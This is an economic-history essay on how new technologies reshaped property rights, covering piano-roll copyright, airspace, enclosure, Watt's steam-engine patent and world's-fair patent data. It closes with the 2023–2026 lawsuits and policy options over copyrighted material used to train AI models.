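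The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in February 1908. Justice Day's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908) defined a copy as a record of the music "in intelligible notation", meaning one that a person could read. Nobody read piano rolls, so the opinion treated them as part of the machine. The same reasoning applied to phonograph records, and The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) told record makers that the ruling mattered greatly to them.

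About a year later, Congress gave composers a limited version of the right the court had refused them. The largest maker of player pianos, the Aeolian Company, had signed exclusive contracts with many publishers that would take effect if the law recognised a right over rolls. A full property right might therefore have given Aeolian control of much of the country's popular music. The Copyright Act of 1909 instead created a compulsory licence. Composers could refuse to let anyone reproduce a song mechanically, but once they had allowed one manufacturer to do so, any other could make its own version without their permission by paying them two cents per roll or record. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time inflation had removed more than four-fifths of its value.

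### The air above a farm

Aircraft shrank a property right. An old common-law maxim held that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the sky. This did no harm while nobody could use the sky. Once aircraft could, the maxim would have made every flight a trespass against the landowners below, and no airline could have bargained with thousands of them. Enforcing the right would have cost far more than landowners could gain from it.

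Congress acted first with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which declared a public right to fly through "navigable airspace", the air above minimum heights that regulators would set. The act did not settle what landowners still owned below those heights. Thomas Lee Causby and his wife kept chickens beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. The armed forces began using the airport in 1942, and bombers came in 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died, many by flying into the walls in fright, and the Causbys gave up the business.

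In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court said that the doctrine that landowners own all the air above their land "has no place in the modern world". It held that they own only as much of that air as they can occupy or use with the land. It also held that low, frequent flights over the Causbys' land had taken part of their property, for which the government must pay.

### Ownership that changed without a new rule

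Who owns a country's wealth can change a great deal without any new rule about what people may own, as happened with land in Britain. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that British wealth was worth roughly seven years of national income in both 1700 and 1910. Farmland accounted for about four of those years in 1700 and well under one in 1910. Factories, railways, urban housing and foreign investments took its place because they grew faster, although farmland did not lose value for most of this period.

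English farmland lost value after the 1870s, partly because railways and steamships brought Britain grain from the American plains that farmers had fenced with barbed wire. The price of wheat in Britain fell from about 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the early 1870s to less than 23 in 1894, and English farm rents fell by about 25%.

In 1873 fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, after which businessmen overtook them. Landowners' political power also declined, partly because voting rights widened, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation. The Settled Land Act of 1882 made it easier for heirs to sell family estates, but no statute transferred landowners' wealth to others. The large owners who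 had gained land through enclosure still held it, but land was becoming less important.

### Political power and the theory

Critics of Demsetz object that his theory treats a society as if it were one person weighing gains against losses. In practice, some people gain, others lose, and the two groups rarely have an equal say. Demsetz acknowledged that wealth depends on who receives a right, but he was mainly explaining when rights appear.

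Enclosure is a good test because Parliament weighed consent by the value of the land each owner held, not by the number of people who agreed. Suppose that enclosing a parish would bring its large landowners £1,000 and cost everyone else £1,200 in lost grazing, fuel and fees. Under the old rule of unanimity, the large owners would have had to buy the others' consent, which would have cost more than they stood to gain. Under Parliament's rule, the enclosure could go ahead and leave the parish as a whole £200 poorer.

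Nobody knows how often this happened. Higher wheat yields don't settle the question, because they leave out the milk, meat and fuel that villagers had taken from the commons. The distribution of the gains is clearer. Enclosing cost at least £12 an acre, so the owner of 20 acres might owe £240, almost five years' income, due at once. Some villagers could not prove their common rights or received no compensation for them. In Northamptonshire the number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure.

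Karl Marx described the enclosure of common land as robbery, and E. P. Thompson called it class robbery according to rules that property owners had written. Most historians now find little corruption in the process, but it could follow the rules and still be unfair, because fewer than one person in ten could vote for the people who made them.

Politics also influenced which parishes enclosed. Heldring and colleagues found that a parish surrounded by successful petitions was 58 to 77 percentage points more likely to enclose than one surrounded by failed ones. The pass rates of the surrounding petitions had no clear relation to soil quality, earlier wealth or the other local conditions they checked. Demsetz's comparison of gains and costs explains fairly well why pressure to enclose built up in the eighteenth century, but much less about where it succeeded or who bore the losses.

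### How long the settlements took

Legislatures took the decisive step on enclosure, copyright, piano rolls and air travel, whereas Demsetz expected property rights to adjust mainly through gradual changes in custom and court precedent. Twice, legislatures or the House of Lords overrode what judges had said. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, expect litigation and regulation to settle today's unclear rights too, such as those over the online content that AI companies use.

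| Case | Starting point | Settlement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Main wave of acts begins, about 1750 | Main wave ends, about 1830 | 80 |
| Barbed wire | Glidden's patent, 1874 | Fence-cutting ends, late 1880s | about 15 |
| Printing | Caxton's press, 1476 | Statute of Anne, 1710 | 234 |
| Player piano | First Pianola, 1895 | Compulsory licence, 1909 | 14 |
| Aircraft | First powered flight, 1903 | *Causby*, 1946 | 43 |

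The later settlements came faster, though the dates depend on what counts as a settlement. It took another 64 years to settle that English copyright would expire, and Congress had opened the upper air to aircraft 20 years before *Causby*. In every case, people were using the technology widely before the rights were settled. By then organised businesses had money at stake, and the result was often a compromise. Booksellers got a right that expired, composers got a fixed fee, and landowners kept only the air they could use.

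These five disputes are a biased sample because all of them reached a settlement. American radio stations have paid songwriters since the 1920s, but a century later they still owed performers nothing for playing their records over the air. The records were valuable to the stations, and collecting a fee for performers would have been no harder than collecting one for songwriters. Broadcasters lobbied against bills that would have given performers a right to payment, and Congress did not pass them.

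## Whether patents drove industrial growth

Earlier technologies changed what people could own, but property rights may also have influenced technology. In 1973 the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas argued that secure rights over inventions helped to start Britain's Industrial Revolution. Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* traces those rights to the Statute of Monopolies of 1624. English monarchs had granted monopolies to raise money for wars and the court, and the statute replaced these grants with a legal right for inventors. The statute came well over a century before the Industrial Revolution, so it cannot have been enough by itself to start it.

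The claim that patents drove industrial growth depends on three premises, each of which could be false on its own. The first is that inventors would not have made the same inventions without the prospect of a reward. The second is that patents supplied that reward, rather than secrecy or reaching the market first. The third is that the gain from new inventions exceeded the loss from blocking rivals. Economic theory does not settle the third premise. In William Nordhaus's 1969 model, longer patents bring more invention. But Suzanne Scotchmer pointed out in 1991 that inventors build on one another's work, so a strong patent on an early invention can make later ones unprofitable.

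### James Watt's patent

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines but burned a lot of coal, because every stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then cooled it. James Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Engineers measured efficiency by an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives a duty of about 9.5 million for a Newcomen engine that John Smeaton improved in 1772, 18 million for Watt's early engines and 26 million for the mature design.

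Watt probably did not need a patent to have the idea for his engine. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, date the idea to late 1764, more than four years before the patent of 1769. Turning it into a product cost far more than Watt had, and his first backer, John Roebuck, failed. When the manufacturer Matthew Boulton took over, only about eight of the patent's 14 years remained, and The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* notes that experiments might have used up some of that time. Boulton lobbied Parliament, which in 1775 extended the patent to 1800. According to Robinson (2010), in *Matthew Boulton and the Art of Parliamentary Lobbying*, some historians have argued that Watt might never have perfected the engine without the extension, and others that the extension blocked progress.

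The partners supplied drawings, supervision and a few special parts at cost. Their profit came from a royalty of one-third of what the customer saved on coal. Suppose a mine would have spent £100 on coal with a Newcomen engine of 10 million duty. A Watt engine of 25 million duty would do the same work with £40 of coal, saving £60. The mine would pay £20 of that saving as a royalty and keep £40.

Many of the best customers were Cornish copper and tin mines, which had to ship in coal from Wales. They welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them. They owed the largest royalties for the winter, when they had the most water to pump and produced the least. Boulton and Watt also refused to license local engineers who wanted to improve the engine. Jonathan Hornblower built a more elaborate two-cylinder engine in 1781, but the partners obstructed its development. Some mines installed "pirate"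 engines in defiance of the patent, which the courts upheld in 1799, a year before it expired.

Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's steam engine patent seriously slowed industrialisation. A draft of their book, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, puts the delay to the Industrial Revolution at "a decade or two". According to the finished version, *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. The engines' fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Boldrin and Levine also argue that Watt blocked the high-pressure engine, which later powered trains and steamboats.

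Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may even have helped, by giving the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to revive an older type of engine that did not infringe it. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they argue that nobody could patent a general idea, so Watt's rights covered only the condenser. Nuvolari, however, reads the patent as covering any engine that used steam as its "working substance". Engineers at the time were also uncertain about the patent's scope, which may have deterred some of them whichever reading was correct.

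In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, Bottomley (2021) uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and "ultimately willing" to license. Given their refusals to license in Cornwall, that willingness may have come late.

The horsepower figures are weak evidence that the patent delayed steam power, because a new technology often spreads faster in its second thirty years than in its first, with or without a patent. Crafts also calculated that steam did very little for British productivity before 1830, so holding it back could hardly have delayed the whole economy by decades. Steam's contribution stayed small for thirty years after the patent expired, so Boldrin and Levine could not easily argue that it was small because Watt had held the technology back. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the patent kept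 particular engineers from improving the engine.

### Engineers who shared their designs

Boulton and Watt received no more orders from the Cornish mines after 1800. Freed from the royalty, the mine owners neglected their engines for about a decade, so the end of the patent did not bring immediate progress. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design, operation and performance of each engine. Around the same time, Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine, did not patent it and let others copy it. His layout became the basis of the "Cornish engine".

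Efficiency then rose steadily. In an 1844 treatise on these engines, William Pole reported that since 1821 the average duty had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. The gains came from higher steam pressure, larger boilers and many small changes that Pole could not attribute to particular people. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Nuvolari considers Cornwall the liveliest engineering community of the time.

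Nuvolari attributes the sharing partly to the technology. No theory could predict how well an engine would work, so comparing many engines was the best way to learn. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained from better pumping anywhere in the district. Managers hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good figure in the journal helped an engineer win the next job. The economist Robert Allen had earlier described similar behaviour among the ironmasters of Cleveland in northern England. From 1850 to 1875 they told their rivals how they built and ran their blast furnaces, and the furnaces became steadily taller and hotter.

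These engineers worked for fees and reputation. Their example is hard to generalise because the people who paid for better engines used them to make money from copper and tin. A firm that sold engines would have been giving away its product by sharing improvements. Cornish engineers were also improving a machine whose basic design Boulton and Watt had already paid to develop.

### The British patent system

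In *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution 1700–1852*, Bottomley defends patents on broader grounds than Watt's case. Bottomley argues that inventors could obtain and enforce patents with relative ease, which put Britain in an exceptional position until other countries passed patent laws in the 1790s. A working paper, *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, argues that by the 1780s the law already treated a patent as a contract between the inventor and the public, and that inventors profited by selling and licensing their rights. Historians had commonly believed instead that English courts ignored patent rights until about 1830, which would have made a patent nearly worthless.

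Patents were easy to get only in a relative sense. In 1851 a British patent cost £100 to £120, around four times the average annual income, and Charles Dickens wrote a story about a poor inventor who has to pay one official after another. Bottomley's *Patenting in England, Scotland and Ireland during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* tests whether inventors still found patents worth buying. Inventors had to pay for a further patent if they wanted protection in Scotland or Ireland, and Bottomley finds that their decisions responded to commercial opportunities. This is good evidence that patentees cared about profit, but it doesn't show how many would have invented without a patent, because every invention in the sample had one.

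### What inventors brought to the world's fairs

Patent counts leave out unpatented inventions, so Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, studied the catalogues of two world's fairs, held at the Crystal Palace in London in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. Committees chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness and rejected more than two-thirds of applicants. The catalogues describe each exhibit and record whether the exhibitor held a patent. Moser classified nearly 33,000 exhibits by industry and used the juries' prizes to measure quality.

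At the Great Exhibition of 1851, British exhibitors had patents on only 11% of their exhibits, and on 15% of those that won prizes. Cheaper patents made little difference. American fees were much lower, but the share of American exhibits with patents was less than five percentage points higher. Inventors who relied on secrecy had reason to stay away from a public exhibition, so the share of all inventions with patents was probably even lower. But the 11% figure counts each exhibit once, whatever its economic value, so it understates the importance of patents if a few patented machines accounted for much of industrialisation.

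The share of inventions that were patented varied by industry. In 1851 it was 20% for British manufacturing machinery, 10% for scientific instruments, 8% for food processing and under 5% for chemicals. Moser attributes the differences to how easily rivals could copy an invention. Rivals could copy a machine by taking it apart, but the chemists of 1851 could not work out how a competitor had made a dye.

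Moser models the inventor as choosing between a patent, which gives certain protection for a fixed period, and secrecy, which gives uncertain protection with no time limit. In a simple case, an invention earns the same profit every year, and each year a rival has a probability *p* of discovering the secret. Secrecy then lasts 1/*p* years on average, so it is worth more than a 14-year patent if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7%.

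Changes in chemistry fit this explanation. Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table in 1869, and advances in chemical analysis made secrets harder to keep. American exhibitors had patents on none of their chemical innovations in 1851, 5% in 1876 and 19% in 1893. In manufacturing machinery, which had always been easy to copy, the patented share of American innovations stayed between 44% and 49% at the fairs from 1851 to 1915.

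### Countries without patents

Switzerland had no patent law at the time of either fair, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869 after free-traders won a political victory. Both decisions had little to do with the state of invention there, so they are useful natural experiments.

At the Crystal Palace, Switzerland had 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, about twice the average for the northern European countries in the study. It also won more than twice the average number of prizes per head. Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of invention, but strong evidence that they changed its direction. Scientific instruments made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents and a seventh of those from other countries. Food processing rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37% in 1876. Inventors in both fields could protect their work fairly well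 by keeping it secret.

For example, the French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès explained his process for making margarine to two Dutch businessmen, Jurgens and van den Bergh, believing that a patent protected it. They began making margarine in 1871 in the Netherlands, where no patent could stop them. After the two split up, van den Bergh improved the taste and kept the method secret, and Jurgens could not copy it until 1905.

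The evidence on the direction of innovation is weaker than the number of exhibits suggests. Patent laws differ between countries, so the comparison has 22 national observations over two years, each divided among seven industries. Switzerland's watch and instrument trades were also much older than the fair. The Dutch comparison is better because it follows one country before and after it abolished patents, although other things changed in those 25 years.

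The evidence on the amount of invention has a different weakness. Swiss and Dutch firms could copy foreign inventions without paying, as the margarine makers did. Their success shows that a small country could do well without patents while its neighbours kept them. It is much less clear whether inventors would have done as well if no country had granted patents.

Donges and Selgert (2021) also used exhibits at world's fairs to study German states that adopted Prussia's patent law, and found that the number of exhibits rose significantly afterwards. They attribute the rise to greater competition and a freer spread of knowledge, so their result supports a well-designed patent law but not the view that stronger exclusion brings more invention.

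### German patents in American hands

Between 1900 and 1910, German firms received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds. In October 1917 Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort, and a week before the armistice it provided for the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed the patents to American firms. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* explains that any genuine American applicant could get a licence on equal terms by paying a royalty.

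Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to measure what happens when a government overrides foreign patents. They divided 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. American firms had taken licences in 336 of these, on 727 German and other enemy patents. The basic calculation is a difference between two changes:

effect = change in patents by American inventors in licensed fields − change in the other fields

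Subtracting the second change removes influences common to both groups, such as tariffs on chemical imports and better scientific training. Each licensed field gained 0.151 extra patents a year, an increase of about 24% over the average of 0.619 per field. Moser and Voena round this to 20% in their summary.

American firms chose to license enemy patents in fields where the country was weak, which makes it less likely that those fields were about to grow anyway. Before the war, American inventors had produced half the patents in those fields, against 85% in all the fields where enemy patents were available. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no increase similar to the Americans'. The result is less secure when each patent counts only in its main field. Licensed fields then gained just 8%, which could be due to chance, although the gain per licence remained statistically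 significant.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because permission to use a patent did not bring the skill to use it. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents but still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs. German firms had also not disclosed their inventions as fully as patents are meant to require. BASF, for example, had described the temperatures and pressures of its ammonia process in detail but left out particulars of the catalyst.

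The loss of their patents did not drive German inventors away either. In the chemical classes that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 American patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. In later work with Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi, Moser found that licensing was associated with a 28% rise in patenting by German inventors. Some of the new patents were of low value and may have served mainly to fend off competitors, but the number of high-value patents also rose, by 17%.

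A state can therefore override foreign patents and strengthen its own industry without deterring foreign inventors, at least in an emergency that they do not expect to recur. The United States had the advantages of a chemical industry able to learn, a market that German firms wanted to re-enter, and a defeated opponent that could not retaliate. It also kept granting patents for new inventions, so the licences removed an old barrier but kept the reward for further work. Governments can still override patents, because World Trade Organization rules permit compulsory licences. Brazil issued one in 2007 for an HIV drug owned by Merck, which called it an expropriation. A government can also open up a domestic firm's patents, as the United States did with the Bell System's in 1956.

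### How far the evidence supports each premise

The argument that inventors needed a reward is most convincing where development was expensive. Watt came up with his engine without a patent, but Boulton probably would not have paid for years of experiments without one. Cornish engineers didn't need that incentive to make small improvements to an engine already in use. For inventions made by AI, the strength of the argument would depend largely on whether development remained expensive.

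Patents rewarded only a minority of inventions. They mattered most for machinery, which was central to industrialisation, so the case that they drove industrial growth is stronger than the overall figure of 11% implies. Even so, most British machinery exhibitors in 1851 had no patent.

The premise that the benefits of patents outweighed the harm from blocking rivals has the least support, because that harm could be large when a patent was broad and later inventors needed to build on it. In 1846 Elias Howe obtained an American patent that covered most sewing machines worth selling. He charged other makers $25 a machine, about a fifth of the price, and a series of lawsuits halted production. In 1856 the main owners combined their patents, which ended their disputes and cut the fees. But outsiders still paid three times as much as members, and Moser reports that sewing speeds improved more slowly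 until the arrangement ended in 1877.

Nobody has compared the total of such losses with the benefits of inventions like Watt's that patents may have made possible. The evidence supports a more modest claim than North and Thomas's: patents helped pay for some expensive machines and influenced which industries inventors chose, but Britain might well have industrialised without them.

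## Who owns the material that AI learns from

Copyright matters more than patents in training AI models, because AI companies train them mostly on writing, pictures and music. The companies collected vast amounts of this material, usually without asking the owners, many of whom have sued since 2023. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month alone.

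Beraja and Yuchtman call training data a "contestable" input. They argue that the rules for using a resource are vague when few people have had reason to fight over it. When a new technology makes the resource valuable, innovators start using it before anyone has settled whether they may, arguably counting on courts and regulators to approve later. The profits attract rival claims, which are fought over in court and eventually in politics. Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar conflicts over low-altitude airspace for delivery drones and over recordings of athletes' movements.

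This resembles what happened around Quebec when the fur trade made animals worth owning, but the comparison fits some kinds of training data better than others. Hardly anyone thought of old forum posts as an asset, but newspapers and picture agencies already owned their work and made a living from it. For them, only the right to use that work for AI training was unsettled.

### What training copies

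A developer downloads the material and stores it as a data set. Software removes duplicates and formatting and cuts the text into short units called tokens. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and the software reduces the errors by adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The finished model consists of those weights and runs without the data set. Verfassungsblog (2025) separates three legal issues: the copying for training, the status of the model, and the model's output.

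Copyright law gives no clear answer because it restricts copying but not learning. Anyone may read a borrowed novel and imitate its style. But to train an AI, a developer has to make complete copies of works, which normally requires permission. Nobody reads these copies, though, and the developer makes them to extract patterns of language that copyright doesn't protect. Most legislators didn't have this use in mind when they wrote their copyright acts.

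### American courts and fair use

American law excuses some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its Claude models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use because its purpose was very different from that of the books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library.

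Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books and reports that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

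In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, 13 authors complained that Meta had trained its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company on training, but mainly because the authors had produced almost no evidence of harm to their sales. A claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other users while downloading them stayed in the case. Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win, since a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. Alsup had dismissed that concern, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. The disagreement matters because most books written with AI copy no protected sentences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each judge decided only on the facts presented.

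The clearest defeat for a developer came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for court rulings. Its larger rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries called headnotes to each ruling. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. ROSS instead hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court rulings, graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the trial judge found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so close that no jury could decide otherwise.

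ROSS's system never showed users a headnote. It returned only passages from court rulings, which nobody owns. ROSS lost anyway, because it had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) bases its objection on merger, the doctrine that denies copyright where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's language. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges specified that the case did not involve generative AI, which produces new text or images, but that lawyers expect others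 to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The ruling does not bind the federal courts in California and New York, which have many of the largest cases.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. It alleges that OpenAI copied its articles without a licence and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them word for word or attributes invented articles to the newspaper. OpenAI replies that training on public web pages is fair use and that verbatim copying is a rare fault it tries to prevent. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November 2026 that American courts had still not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

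### Whether a model is itself a copy

Courts in London and Munich answered this question differently within a week of each other in November 2025. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights stored none of the photographs, and later gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling. Getty won only on trade marks, for a small number of images that carried versions of its watermark. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, a company providing a model cannot shift liability for such trade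 mark infringement to its users.

The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that a memorised text is a copy even if it exists only as numbers spread across a model's weights. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the users had asked only simple questions. The ruling was open to appeal.

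The rulings differ partly because GEMA could show the model reproducing its lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures. If other courts follow Munich, a developer may have to prevent memorisation or pay for it, even where training is lawful. The Munich court's reasoning is also the opposite of that of the US Supreme Court, which held in 1908 that a piano roll was not a copy because nobody could read it.

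### Chatbots that retrieve the news

Many chatbots now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, so they can use an article long after training has ended. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over answers that its Gemini chatbot gave in 2023 and 2024. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes one answer, a detailed summary of an article about the singer Kozsó, who planned to release dolphins into Lake Balaton. The case is the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice.

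On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, proposed how it should decide. According to the press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He nevertheless advised that EU law generally allows training on protected works. For answers that draw on a retrieved article, infringement would depend on whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible measures against it. The advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

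Szpunar's test may help publishers less than it first appears to, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A reader who learns from Gemini that a singer wants dolphins in Lake Balaton may not click on the article, and the publisher could have no claim if the chatbot's answer doesn't copy the article's wording.

### Rules in four jurisdictions

The EU rule on training is an exception for "text and data mining", which a 2019 directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, even commercially, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* points out that the exception covers only copies made for text and data mining.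 The Munich court refused on that ground to apply the exception to memorised lyrics.

Japan went further in 2018 by allowing copying for data analysis and other uses that don't involve enjoying what the work expresses, unless the copying unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Britain is the strictest of the four, with an exception only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending the exception to commercial training unless owners opted out, but musicians and writers fiercely opposed the plan.

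| Jurisdiction | Commercial training without permission | Owner's right to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful if a court finds fair use | None in general |
| EU | Lawful with lawful access | Yes |
| Britain | Outside the research exception | Unnecessary, since owners must consent |
| Japan | Lawful unless it unreasonably harms the owner | None in general |

These differences matter less in practice than they seem to, because copyright is territorial and a company can choose where to train. Getty, for example, could not use one of the strictest laws, even though it was in Getty's favour. The EU's AI Act is meant to close this gap by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, wherever the training took place. An opt-out also helps only those owners who know about it and can apply it to every copy of their work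 online.

### Who should pay, and how

The economic case for free use is that any number of models can learn from the same book, so a fee may prevent a use that would have harmed nobody. Negotiating fees can also cost more than the material is worth. Suppose a developer wants ten million works, each with a different owner. Each work adds $20 to the value of the model, and each owner would accept $5, so trade could produce a total gain of $150 million. But if finding each owner and agreeing a contract costs $50, the developer would lose $35 on every licence, so it would sign none.

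Individual licences let owners refuse, and their prices reflect what buyers will pay. They suit a newspaper group or a picture agency, which can license a large archive in a single contract. An individual author has much less bargaining power, because a model trained on ten million works would be almost as good without any one of them, even if the works are worth a great deal together.

Even publishers may lack the power to bargain. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can negotiate with companies such as Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy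 in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, while creators still lack both control and a fair share of the money.

A compulsory licence would remove the cost of bargaining. In the example, a collecting society could license all ten million works at $10 each and spend $2 per work on administration. The developer would gain $10 on each work, and the owner would receive $8 for something worth $5 to them. But the rate would be hard to set without a market price as a guide, and a legislature may leave it unchanged for too long, as Congress did with piano rolls.

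A levy goes further by removing the need to trace which works a company used. Many European countries already charge one on copying devices and blank media, because nobody can monitor what people copy at home. A 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise about $1 billion a year at July 2026 levels. The money would be easy to collect but very hard to divide fairly. Split equally, it would come to $100 per work for ten million works, or $1 per page for a billion web pages.

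EU countries may not be free to choose either scheme on their own. In a case about a Belgian law, Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November 2026 that a government may supervise talks between press publishers and online services and make the services hand over relevant information, but that publishers must remain free to refuse permission or give it without charge (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). If the judges agree, a national compulsory licence for news articles would be hard to defend, and the EU would probably have to legislate.

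### What owners have received and lost

The $3,000 a book in the Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to the value of training data. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic paid to remove the risk of damages on 482,000 books, which could have totalled from about $360 million to $72 billion. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought a printed copy of each book at the shop price, scanned it and trained on it.

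Voluntary deals are better evidence, although the parties rarely publish the terms. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use, split equally between author and publisher. The Wall Street Journal valued the agreement between its parent company, News Corp, and OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and Reuters put Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year. The buyers may have been paying partly for legal safety, convenient access or material that was not yet public. These prices come from large sellers with distinctive material, so they are poor evidence of what an ordinary web page would fetch.

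Free use can also reduce the supply of new material. Suppose an article costs $1,000 to produce and earns $1,200 from its readers. If a quarter of those readers use chatbots instead, it earns $900 and the publisher stops producing such articles. A payment of just over $100 per article would make them profitable again, but no chatbot company has much reason to offer it if its rivals can use the same articles for free. The problem arises when AI replaces the original, so a model that merely learns grammar from a novel doesn't cause it.

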